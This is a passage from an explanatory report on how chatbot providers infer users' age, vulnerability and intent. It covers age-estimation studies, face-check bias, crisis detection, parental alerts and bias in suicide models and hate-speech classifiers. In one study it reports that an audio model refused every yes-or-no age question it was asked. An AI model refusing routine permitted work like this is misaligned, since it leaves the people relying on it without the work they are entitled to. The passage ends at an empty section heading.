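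Adults whose habits resemble those of teenagers are the most likely to be misclassified as minors. TechRadar names people who have newer accounts, use ChatGPT late at night or ask about teen-relevant topics, and adds that similar tools at YouTube and Instagram have drawn the same complaints. The list is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about the signals used to infer age, not on a count of errors.

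### Text

A chatbot that runs inside another company's app may have no account history, only the current conversation. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built for this situation and tested on Chinese dialogues. The system first decides whether to estimate age at all, then whether the speaker is a minor.

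The system first decides whether to estimate age at all, to prevent needless profiling. It should do so only when the request concerns the age, school stage or youth-related risk of the speaker or of another participant whom the request singles out. Several weak signs that agree can also justify an estimate, but a single school-related word, an emotional outburst or a mention of family is not enough. On a separate set of requests, Zhang and colleagues improved the instruction that states this rule until the system made an estimate in 86% of the warranted cases, up from 72%, with almost no loss of precision. The system still failed to check for a minor in about one in seven warranted cases.

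For the second decision, the system has to work out whom each clue describes. "She has her mock exams next week" may come from a mother talking about her daughter, and "my parents took my phone away when I was fifteen" from a forty-year-old recalling the past. Zhang and colleagues require the model to quote the words it relies on, and they exclude the chatbot's guesses and anything about other people or the speaker's past. They give a lot of weight to a current school assignment or a settled adult responsibility. They count moodiness, family conflict and writing style only if several of these clues agree and no stronger evidence contradicts them.

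The underlying language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues surround it with what they call a harness, which consists of instructions, similar cases retrieved from the training dialogues, a set output format and automatic checks. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, examines the errors and proposes changes to the harness. The system keeps a change only if it improves at least one measure without lowering the main score or causing a check to fail. It kept 11 of the 25 proposed changes.

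The benchmark has 8,328 dialogues, of which 1,665 form the test set, split almost evenly between minors and adults. Compared with asking the same Gemini model directly, the full system raised average precision (a measure of how well the scores rank minors above adults) by 7.60 percentage points and the F1 score by 6.37 points. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged users who are minors, with recall, the share of minors who are flagged. Most of the improvement came from wrongly flagging fewer adults. Judging from the published precision and recall, the share of adults wrongly flagged fell from about 18% to about 6%, while the share of minors missed fell only from 11.8% to 9.6%.

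Removing the requirement to quote evidence raised the share of missed minors to 13.9%, even though the requirement might seem to restrict the system. Zhang and colleagues think it helps the model retain clues that are weak individually and scattered over several turns.

These dialogues are largely synthetic. For just over half, a language model expanded anonymised posts by people seeking psychological help into conversations. The rest were based on topics from 24 school textbooks and 15 adult courses or exams. The ground-truth label is therefore the life stage the dialogue was written to portray, not a real person's age. In the study-related dialogues, the curriculum determined the label, so the data apparently include no adults relearning school algebra. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Machine-written teenagers may be easier to recognise than real ones, but the benchmark's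 adults were deliberately hard to classify, such as young adults with teenage-sounding worries and students cramming for professional exams.

The even split between minors and adults also raises the positive predictive value, which was 94% in the test. If one user in ten were a minor, the same error rates would give a value of about 62%, and asking the model directly would give about 35%.

People find the task difficult too. Zhang and colleagues asked 50 adults to judge 40 of the test dialogues, chosen to include many difficult ones. They were right 72.6% of the time overall, but only 54.8% of the time on dialogues classed as borderline, which is little better than chance. The researchers advise against taking any high-stakes automatic action based on the system's output alone. When there is too little evidence, their benchmark counts the speaker as an adult, the opposite of OpenAI's default.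 They note that a deployed system could instead ask for clarification or take the cautious view.

Language models have done far worse with real children's words. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, gave language models transcripts of about 30 seconds of classroom talk by American children aged roughly 8 to 11. Gemini and GPT-4o each judged the child to be over 13 more than half the time. With only six seconds of transcript, Gemini's average estimate rose from 11.3 years to 16.2. A short transcript may contain little that marks the speaker as a child. The Chinese benchmark involved a different language, ages and models, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to doubt that a low error rate on scripted dialogues would carry over to real children.

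### Voice

Young children tend to talk to AI products instead of typing, and a voice has cues, such as pitch and articulation, that a transcript loses. Stewart and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether general-purpose models that take in audio directly can use those cues. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview and its successor gpt-audio, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. The recordings came from 28 children aged 5 to 10 talking to voice assistants (the Kids VA collection) and from 250 of the classroom speakers (the MyST collection). For each clip, the researchers asked three times each whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was.

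Since every child was under 13, any "yes" to the first question was a false negative, meaning the model mistook a minor for someone older. (Stewart and colleagues call this a false positive.) The table shows how often each model made this error when it gave a usable answer.

| Recordings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio Preview | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MyST, 30 seconds** | 11.6% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
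| **MyST, 6 seconds** | 15.5% | 42.5% | 29.7% |
| **Kids VA, scripted** | 3.6% | Not available | 23.8% |
| **Kids VA, spontaneous** | 9.5% | Not available | 39.5% |
| **Kids VA, with background noise** | 6.1% | Not available | 17.4% |

The same model produced both the lowest and the highest rate, and the main difference between the two results is the length of the clip. No law or earlier study sets an acceptable rate, so Stewart and colleagues set their own limit of 5%, which three of the twelve results meet. Every model that answered also judged some of the children to be over 18.

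In the scripted Kids VA clips, Gemini's estimates rose with the children's true ages (a correlation of 0.54), but its average error was 1.5 years, and guessing seven for every child would have been off by only 1.1. Gemini and GPT-4o erred more than half the time when given transcripts of 30-second recordings, but in only 11.6% and 2.5% of answers, respectively, when given the audio. Many voice products transcribe speech first and give the language model only the words, so their performance may be closer to the transcript results.

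Even when a model's error rate per answer is low, its chance of making at least one error on a given child can be much higher. In the background-noise condition, Gemini wrongly answered "yes" 6.1% of the time. But it was tested on each of the 28 children 27 times, with three repetitions in each of nine sound conditions, and 67.9% of the children got at least one wrong "yes". The figure would have been about 82% if the errors had been independent, but Gemini made more errors on some children than on others. This matters for age checks because a child who fails can often try again, and one wrong "yes" is enough to get in.

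Taking the majority answer would have helped here, since Gemini's answers were not mostly wrong for any of the 28 children. On the six-second classroom clips, however, the three models gave mostly wrong answers for between 12% and 38% of the children, and collecting more answers would not have corrected those errors.

Stewart and colleagues also ran into three faults that produced no warning, error code or change in the format of the answers. The first was in Google's client library, which sent the recordings to Gemini. The version current at the time encoded each audio file twice, so the model received an unreadable string of characters instead of a voice. It still gave confident ages for 70 of 84 clips and described young children as having the resonant pitch of mature adults. The average estimate was 36.8 years, and the true average was 7.4. For one seven-year-old, the estimate dropped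 from 48 to 7 after a library update. The researchers had spent months on other explanations, such as background noise and sample rates, before they inspected the data leaving their computer and found that each file was a third too long.

The second fault came from a change of model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview in May 2026, during data collection, and replaced it with gpt-audio. The new model refused each of the two yes-or-no questions all 924 times it was asked. It sometimes responded to the open question about age, but only to ask for the clip it had already received. A company that had tested its age check on the old model could not have relied on that test after the switch.

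Third, some of the models' answers contradicted each other. In 3.2% of 8,340 pairs, a model classified a speaker as over 18 but not over 13. Nemotron's results depended at least as much on the wording of the question as on the child. When asked yes or no, it classified 39.5% of speakers in spontaneous Kids VA speech as over 13, but when asked for an age, it gave one over 13 for only 8.9% of the same clips. The pattern reversed on six-second transcripts, where its age estimates averaged 22.4 years but it answered "yes" to the over-13 question only 1.2% of the time.

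Published error rates are also comparable only if they count refusals and other non-answers in the same way. GPT-4o's 42.5% error rate on six-second clips excludes refusals, technical errors and unclear replies, which made up about two thirds of the attempts. A real product would still have to decide how to treat these users. Treating them all as children lowers the error rate to 14.7%, while treating them all as adults raises it to 80.1%. On the Kids VA clips, gpt-audio never judged a voice, so its error rate would be either 0% or 100%, depending on the same choice.

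Stewart and colleagues suggest asking the model both whether a user is over 13 and how old the user is, and accepting the user as over 13 only if it answers "yes" and estimates an age of at least 13. This brought the error rate below 3% in ten of the twelve audio conditions. Children could still get through by retrying, since 23.6% of them passed at least once with Nemotron on the short classroom clips. Stewart and colleagues also recommend testing the whole path from microphone to answer, recording all software versions and repeating the test on a schedule.

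A provider also needs to know how many adults a voice check would lock out, which the study doesn't measure because its speakers included no teenagers or adults. A model that answered "no" every time would have scored perfectly. All the speakers used American English, so the study doesn't show how the models handle other accents. Stewart and colleagues did not test software built specifically to estimate age from speech, which may do better. Earlier research they cite found that people can estimate a child's age from isolated syllables with an average error of about 1.8 years.

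### Face

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public test of algorithms that estimate age from faces. Companies can submit algorithms at any time, and NIST runs them on government photos of people whose ages are on record. NIST reports that the best algorithm in 2014 was off by 4.3 years on average. The leading ones are now off by less than three years, while people guessing a stranger's age from a passport-style photo are off by about eight, according to Loughborough University's *UK Home Office to use AI age estimation on asylum seekers*.

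An average error across all ages is of limited use to a provider that only needs to know whether a user is over a certain age. An error of three years is harmless for a 40-year-old, but can cause a 16-year-old to be classified as an adult. In October 2024, the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16 was 1.88 years, achieved by the British company Yoti (Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*). That is close to the two-year margin in the European Commission's example of poor practice, although a margin and an average are different measures.

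NIST therefore also tests fixed thresholds. In "Challenge 25", software accepts people as over 18 only if it estimates that they are at least 25. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports how often people aged 14 to 17 pass. The lowest rate in May 2026 was 1.7%, for an algorithm from the German company Dermalog, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. NIST calls this a false positive, but for a safeguard that detects minors it is a false negative. The safety margin also means that adults under 25 fail the check when the software estimates their age correctly.

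Even the better algorithms perform differently for men and women. Entrust's Onfido algorithm failed to pass 6.0% of the women and 12.8% of the men who were old enough, so men would have to show a document about twice as often. Biometric Update reports that these were the lowest and second-lowest such rates in the test so far.

The most detailed analysis of differences by region of birth is *Asylum by Algorithm*, a June 2026 investigation by Lighthouse Reports. It used NIST's data on an algorithm from Cognitec, a German company that supplies facial age estimation to the UK's immigration authorities. Across NIST's four sets of photos, the algorithm classified more than half of 16-year-olds from West Africa as over 18, compared with less than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe. On photos from US border crossings, it classified more than two thirds of all 16-year-olds as adults.

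Poor pictures explain part of this. According to NIST (2026), border officers took those photos with a webcam, often at an angle or in bad light, and the eyes are on average only 38 pixels apart, compared with 69 in the visa photos. A phone selfie will often be sharper. Cognitec told Biometric Update (*From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*) that bias often has to do with image quality, that every algorithm in NIST's test shows demographic differences and that its own differences are small for its level of accuracy. But image quality alone is unlikely to explain a gap between West Africans and Eastern Europeans that persists across four sets of photos.

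Other results suggest that developers can narrow such gaps. In February 2026, an algorithm from the US company ROC had the lowest average errors in NIST's test for several groups, including South Asian women (2.5 years), West African women (2.9) and West African men (2.5) (Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*). These figures are averages over all ages, though, so the error at 16 could be larger. NIST also uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, so its West African group doesn't include Black teenagers born in Chicago or London.

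The harm from an error depends on where the software is used. A minor whom a chatbot mistakes for an adult loses some protections, while a child seeking asylum whom the Home Office mistakes for an adult loses the support and protection due to a child. According to Home Office figures, the software's average error for girls from Sub-Saharan Africa is 4.6 years. The existing process, which does not use facial age estimation, wrongly classed 755 children as adults in 2025. The software should be compared with those human decisions, but critics fear that officials will use its estimates to support decisions they would have made anyway.

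### A selfie as the remedy

An adult whom OpenAI's system wrongly flags as a minor can correct the error with a selfie, but the selfie check also estimates age. It can wrongly classify the adult as a minor again, or pass a minor whom the behavioural system had correctly flagged.

Suppose the invented service from the first section grew to 10,000 users, including 1,000 minors. The safeguard flags 800 of the minors and misses 200, and it also flags 900 adults. Everyone who is flagged then takes a selfie for a face check that rejects 10% of adults and passes 25% of minors. The check returns 810 of the 900 flagged adults to the adult version, leaving 90 wrongly restricted. But it also passes 200 of the 800 flagged minors, which doubles the number of missed minors from 200 to 400. A stricter check that passed only 2% of minors would let 16 of them through, but it would reject more adults.

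Both rates in this example are assumptions, because OpenAI's help page gives no error rate for Persona's selfie check. Many minors will not take the selfie, and those who do are probably the older-looking ones. The flagged adults are probably younger than most adults, since the system flagged them for behaving like teenagers, and a 19-year-old is much harder than a 45-year-old to distinguish from a 17-year-old by face. The two steps may therefore misjudge the same people, and a face check that works for 90% of all adults could work for a much smaller share of flagged adults.

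Wrongly passing a minor as an adult is also harder to undo than wrongly flagging an adult as a minor. OpenAI stops predicting age once a user has verified, so a 16-year-old who gets through the selfie check keeps the adult version even if the account later looks like a teenager's. A minor might also ask an older brother to sit in front of the camera. NIST's test doesn't cover that kind of deception, and its slides place checks for a live person and for spoofing outside the scope of the evaluation.

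Finally, the selfie can introduce a demographic bias that the behavioural system did not have. If the face check has a bias like the one in Cognitec's results, West African 16-year-olds will pass as adults more often than Eastern European ones, and so lose the protection of the teen version. An auditor who examined only the behavioural predictions would miss this. Asking for a document avoids most of these problems, but shuts out adults who have none or refuse to send it. A provider could instead treat a selfie as weaker evidence than a document and keep predicting the user's age after a selfie alone, though some adults would then have to prove their age twice.

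## Inferring vulnerability

A chatbot user may be vulnerable because of an acute risk, emotional dependence on the chatbot, or a lasting condition that makes some ordinary answers dangerous. Acute risk includes suicidal intent, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions or hearing voices) and mania (an abnormally elated or driven state, often with very little sleep). Since these states can pass quickly, a detector must rely mostly on what the person is writing now.

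Emotional dependence develops over weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes it as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Much of the evidence for this is outside the chat. A provider can see that someone talks to the chatbot for three hours every night, but not that they have stopped seeing friends. The hours alone don't show dependence, because a novelist working on a draft may spend just as long with the chatbot.

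A lasting condition is hard to infer because the user may have mentioned it only once, months ago, or never. In tests of ChatGPT's teen version, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute posed as a 17-year-old who asked the chatbot to approve a diet of 1,400 calories a day before a competition. Many adults could follow such a diet safely, but the fictional user had been in residential treatment for an eating disorder and was fainting after practice, so approving the diet could have put someone like her in hospital.

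### Where the labels come from

To train or test a detector, someone has to decide which users really were vulnerable. They can ask clinicians to rate conversations, wait for later events or ask the users themselves.

Clinicians can rate thousands of transcripts quickly, but they can't ask the follow-up questions they would ask a patient. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether ChatGPT's reply was desirable, not whether the user was at risk, so the figure doesn't measure how reliably a clinician can recognise a suicidal user from a transcript. Some of that agreement could also be chance. If half the replies were desirable, two clinicians rating at random would agree 50% of the time, and the reported figures would be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

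Later events, such as a death or a hospital admission for self-harm, are an incomplete measure of vulnerability, though they look more objective. Many people who harm themselves never go to a hospital, and coroners class some suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined cause. Timely help may also prevent such an event in someone who was vulnerable.

Self-reports cover people who have never seen a doctor, and there is often no better source of information about loneliness or dependence. However, people conceal suicidal thoughts and take back what they have said. One of the institute's testers, posing as a 13-year-old, described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then wrote that it was all a joke. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult, but also said it had removed the disclosures from its memory.

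A vulnerability detector reproduces the errors in its training labels. If clinicians overlook people who describe distress in unfamiliar terms, a model trained on their ratings will probably overlook those people too. Testing the model against more ratings by the same clinicians will not reveal the problem.

### Detecting distress in conversations

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 are the best-known figures on how often users show signs of these conditions. Some users and messages belong in more than one row.

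| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Suicidal planning or intent** | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| **Psychosis or mania** | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| **Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT** | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users is based only on explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users in September 2026. If that share of users has not changed, about 1.5 million people a week send ChatGPT messages that explicitly suggest suicidal planning or intent.

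These estimates depend on the same detection methods whose errors we want to know. OpenAI counts conversations that match its own definitions, so the 0.15% figure excludes users who hide a plan and may include a screenwriter drafting a suicide note. OpenAI warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve. It also says that a system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of such rare conversations.

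After a detection, the chatbot can show a crisis line or change its reply, for example by refusing to give details of a method and encouraging the user to contact someone. The provider can also switch to another model mid-conversation. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently. In the most serious cases, a human reviewer reads the conversation and may alert a parent or another contact.

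Most published results measure how well a model replies to vulnerable users rather than how well it detects them. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated grading rated its October 2025 model 91% compliant with the desired behaviour, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. A good reply to a suicidal user suggests that the model detected the danger, but a model that replied gently to everyone could also score well without detecting it.

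Anthropic runs a separate classifier on conversations in its Claude app and shows a banner with helplines when the classifier finds a possible risk of suicide or self-harm. Risk that builds up slowly is harder to detect. Anthropic reported in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) that Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations.

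A warning sign may also appear in a different conversation from the dangerous request. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that a specially trained model writes and ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI says that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rate, so we can't tell how many cases the system still handles badly. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistake in a note could affect every later conversation that uses it.

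OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only in cases of possible self-harm or harm to others. This protects privacy, but it also means the summaries are not designed to keep a record of a lasting condition such as the 17-year-old's eating disorder.

Outside testers have found ChatGPT's responses to vulnerable teenagers uneven. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical service. After the teen version launched in August 2026, ChatGPT offered one for 74% of these prompts, compared with 77% before. Its rate of involving a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, and from 63%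 to 3% on depression. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused the declines.

ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the psychiatrists thought none of them called for one. Some of these referrals may have been sensible suggestions to see a doctor. But if the system gives unneeded referrals and also misses a quarter of the needed ones, it needs a better detector.

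Unlike most other safeguards, a chatbot can ask the user questions. Before the teen version launched, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the crisis prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the user currently felt faint. After the launch, only 13% did. The answers would have helped the system distinguish an emergency from an old worry, and a user who would never mention a plan unprompted might admit to one when asked.

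### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Alerting someone outside the conversation reveals what the system has inferred, so OpenAI has people review the case first. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process for adults. The user nominates another adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that seems seriously concerning, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then aim to review the case within an hour. If they agree with the software, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up, without quoting the chat.

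For teenagers, the alert goes to a parent with a linked account. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), trained reviewers also take part in these decisions, and parents don't otherwise see the conversations. The alerts originally covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI added eating disorders in August 2026. When the teen version launched, Torney and Radesky pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that the public did not know how many alerts the system misses or how long alerts take to arrive.

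In 2025, Common Sense Media found in tests that alerts about suicide or self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late. In 2026, its Youth AI Safety Institute opened more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert.

Older test accounts did trigger some alerts. Before the launch, an account registered to a 13-year-old sent 990 prompts over several weeks and triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts and triggered two alerts, both within an hour of the testing on those topics. The institute concluded that alerts depend on how much sensitive conversation an account has built up rather than on how serious a single disclosure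 is.

OpenAI disputes the test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, quotes a spokesperson who said that most of the tests may have started and finished before the parental controls took effect, which can take hours after accounts are linked. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert, but it has not said how many. The accounts with long histories had also been linked for a long time, so the test can't separate the two explanations. Linking new accounts, waiting a day and then making one explicit disclosure from each would separate them.

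If the institute is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a suicide plan for the first time without triggering an alert. OpenAI says teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, so many would need a long time to build the history the test accounts had.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ran a smaller test for its November 2026 report *Safety Not Found*. It registered four ChatGPT accounts to 13-year-olds and linked each to a parent's account in the same country. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the Irish parent account received two alerts, the British one received one, and the American and Canadian ones received none. All three alerts concerned suicide or self-harm rather than eating disorders or drugs. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child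 Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports the group's conclusion that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases.

With only one account per country, the differences between countries may be due to chance. The missing alerts about drugs are also weak evidence of failure, since drug use is not among the topics that OpenAI's alerts are known to cover. The missing alerts about eating disorders are stronger evidence, because OpenAI had announced alerts on that topic three months earlier.

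Dividing the number of alerts by the number of worrying prompts would not give a valid miss rate, because one alert may be the right response to fifty messages from the same teenager, and a message can call for a hotline number without justifying an alert to a parent. When no alert arrives, the tests don't show whether the software missed the danger or a reviewer decided against notifying the parent. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that when ChatGPT fails to block harmful content, it is usually because the classifier underestimated the content's severity. The same error could explain missing alerts, but OpenAI has not said that it does.

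None of these tests measured false alarms, and even a correct inference can lead to a harmful alert. The institute's invented teenagers included a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. Adults can choose a safe person as their trusted contact, but a teenager's alert goes to the linked parent, who may be the source of the danger. A reviewer who reads the conversation might notice this, which is a good reason to keep a person in the process even if the software becomes very accurate.

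### Suicide prediction in medicine

Researchers have tried for decades to predict suicide from medical records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Many of the models ranked patients' risk well, but for deaths by suicide most had a positive predictive value of 1% or less, mainly because suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients.

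Such models can still be useful. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits Using Electronic Health Records* (2018), Simon, Johnson and colleagues found that the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicide deaths in the following 90 days. A clinic could reasonably use that score to decide whom to phone, though it would be a poor reason to detain someone. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has advised clinicians since 2022 not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who should be offered treatment.

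These results don't transfer directly to chatbots, because the models forecast death in the coming months, whereas a crisis detector is meant to recognise a person's current state, which they may be describing openly. Someone who writes that they intend to die tonight may well survive the year, but flagging the message would still be correct. A provider should therefore state what its detector is meant to find, because the detector's positive predictive value could be high for current suicidal thoughts but below 1% for death by suicide.

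### Unequal recording of risk

Medical models can also work much worse for some groups. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide After Mental Health Visits* (Coley, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) examined almost 14 million visits to seven US health systems. Suicide followed 3,143 of the visits within 90 days. The researchers trained two kinds of model on the patients' records and checked how many of those 3,143 visits had scores in the top tenth.

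One of the models, a logistic regression, caught 62% of the visits by white patients that preceded a suicide, but only 10% of those by American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The 10% figure is very uncertain because it is based on few deaths, but even the top of its confidence interval (0% to 23%) is far below the rate for white patients. Both models also did poorly at ranking Black patients by risk. Using the other model, a random forest, did not remove the differences between groups.

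Patients with no recorded race or ethnicity had the highest suicide rate of any group, and the logistic regression identified only 27.5% of their cases. An auditor who dropped everyone without a recorded race, as is common in data cleaning, would have excluded some of the people the model served worst.

Coley and colleagues suggest that unequal access to care explains part of the difference. The models rely on earlier diagnoses, prescriptions and recorded suicide attempts. A patient who cannot afford a psychiatrist, or has good reason to distrust one, may be just as ill as another patient but have far fewer of these on record, and the models associate a sparse record with low risk.

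Unequal access to care can also make an audit misleading. Suppose groups A and B each include 20 people who will harm themselves this year, and a model flags anyone with an earlier attempt on record. In group A, 15 of the 20 have such a record, but in group B only 6 do, because fewer of them could get care. The model flags 75% of the cases in A and 30% in B.

An auditor will find this gap only if hospitals record later self-harm equally well in both groups. If they record all 20 cases in group A but only 8 in group B, including the 6 that the model flagged, the auditor will calculate that the model caught 15 of 20 cases in A and 6 of 8 in B. Both rates are 75%, so the model will appear fair. It actually caught only 6 of 20 cases in group B, because it missed all 12 people whose self-harm nobody recorded.

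Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented a similar problem outside mental health in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. US health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a proxy for medical need, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

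A chatbot provider usually has no medical records, but the same mechanism can affect it. If alerts depend on accumulated history, the system will have less to use for teenagers who share a device, change accounts or delete their chats. People who have been in therapy may also have learned to describe their distress in clinical terms, which both raters and models recognise easily. This second effect is plausible, but I know of no test that isolates it.

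Better records would not solve every problem with language. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared the Facebook posts of 868 Black and white Americans who had also completed a depression questionnaire. Frequent use of "I", a well-known sign of depression, was associated with more severe depression in white participants but not in Black participants. Models that predicted depression from the posts worked poorly for Black participants even when trained only on Black participants' posts. These models were much simpler than current chatbots, which may pick up signs that word counts miss.

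Differences between languages and cultures may be even larger. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe often describe depression as *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", which a detector built around English phrases could mistake for ordinary worry. OpenAI's clinicians have practised in 60 countries, but the company did not break down its October 2025 results by language, dialect or ethnic group. The two 2026 tests of parental alerts used accounts in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland.

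A provider could begin to fill this gap without knowing any user's ethnicity. It could ask native speakers to reword the same set of disclosures the way people in their community would say them, have local clinicians confirm that the versions are equally serious, and compare how often the detector flags each version.

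## Inferring intent

A security tester and an attacker may send a chatbot the same request, such as to find the weak points in a hospital's login page. Only the tester has the hospital's permission, but nothing in the request shows this. Even people who meet a tester in person can misjudge whether the work is authorised. In 2019, a sheriff in Iowa had two professional testers arrested inside a county courthouse at night, although the state's court administration had hired their company to try to break in. The testers showed the deputies their letter of authorisation, but the sheriff disputed that the state could permit a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The deputies could question the men and phone the people named in the letter, whereas a chatbot provider usually has only the text.

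### A message, a conversation or an account

A single message often shows how much damage an answer could do, and occasionally contains an open threat, but it rarely shows why the person is asking. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about some chats. Coming from an unknown adult, it suggests grooming, but an older sibling might send it while planning a surprise present. A classifier that receives only the text has to treat both messages alike.

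A conversation can reveal a purpose that no single message does, as when someone asks how a type of lock works, then mentions a neighbour's address, then asks how to find out when a house is empty. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also notes that some patterns emerge only over a long chat or several chats. But the user supplies all the context, and the provider can't check it. Longer conversations also contain more innocent material that looks suspicious. A crime novelist, for example, may return to the same murder for months, with a named victim, a weapon and a date.

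An account's history can show whether someone keeps coming back to a subject, and whether general curiosity has turned into practical questions. Collecting that history means reading or scoring far more private conversation. An account also may not correspond to one person, since families may share one and some people may have more than one. A long fixation on violence does not prove that someone is planning it, because some people write about violence to cope with fear or anger.

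OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools to flag conversations or accounts. Trained staff then review the flagged material, along with the surrounding chat and any pattern over time. The company says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up worrying signals without fully capturing intent.

A provider can avoid guessing at intent by withholding an answer from everyone. In October 2026, OpenAI announced limits of this kind on detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. This treats users equally, but it also withholds the answer from historians and journalists.

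### How wording becomes a sign of hostility

Most research on bias in text safeguards concerns detectors of hate speech and toxic language. A provider may well use hostility as a proxy for a plan to hurt someone, in which case the detectors' errors carry over to its inferences about intent.

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it picks up whatever features of the text tend to accompany the label. Suppose 10% of all posts in a training set are abusive, but 60% of those containing the word "gay" are abusive, because abusers use the word often and the set includes few ordinary conversations among gay people. The classifier will learn to treat the word itself as evidence of abuse. On a service where gay users talk about their daily lives, it will flag many of their harmless posts.

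Examples of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly way, are similarly scarce. HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors, includes such uses. Its creators tested four detectors in 2021, and Sabadin and colleagues report that these correctly judged only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs but almost all of the harmless swearing. The detectors had probably seen plenty of friendly swearing in training. A small safety model released in 2025 still flagged 52% of the harmless reclaimed slurs.

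Dialect can lead human raters to mislabel training data. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. When the researchers told raters a tweet's likely dialect, the raters became less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from raters misreading the dialect.

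Safeguards need separate tests for text written by members of a group and text about that group. A Black user who asks about mortgages in African American English doesn't mention any group, while a white historian who asks about lynching does. Errors on text written by members of a group affect those members as users. Errors on text about the group can affect anyone who discusses it, and missed attacks on the group leave its members unprotected.

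### Text written by a group

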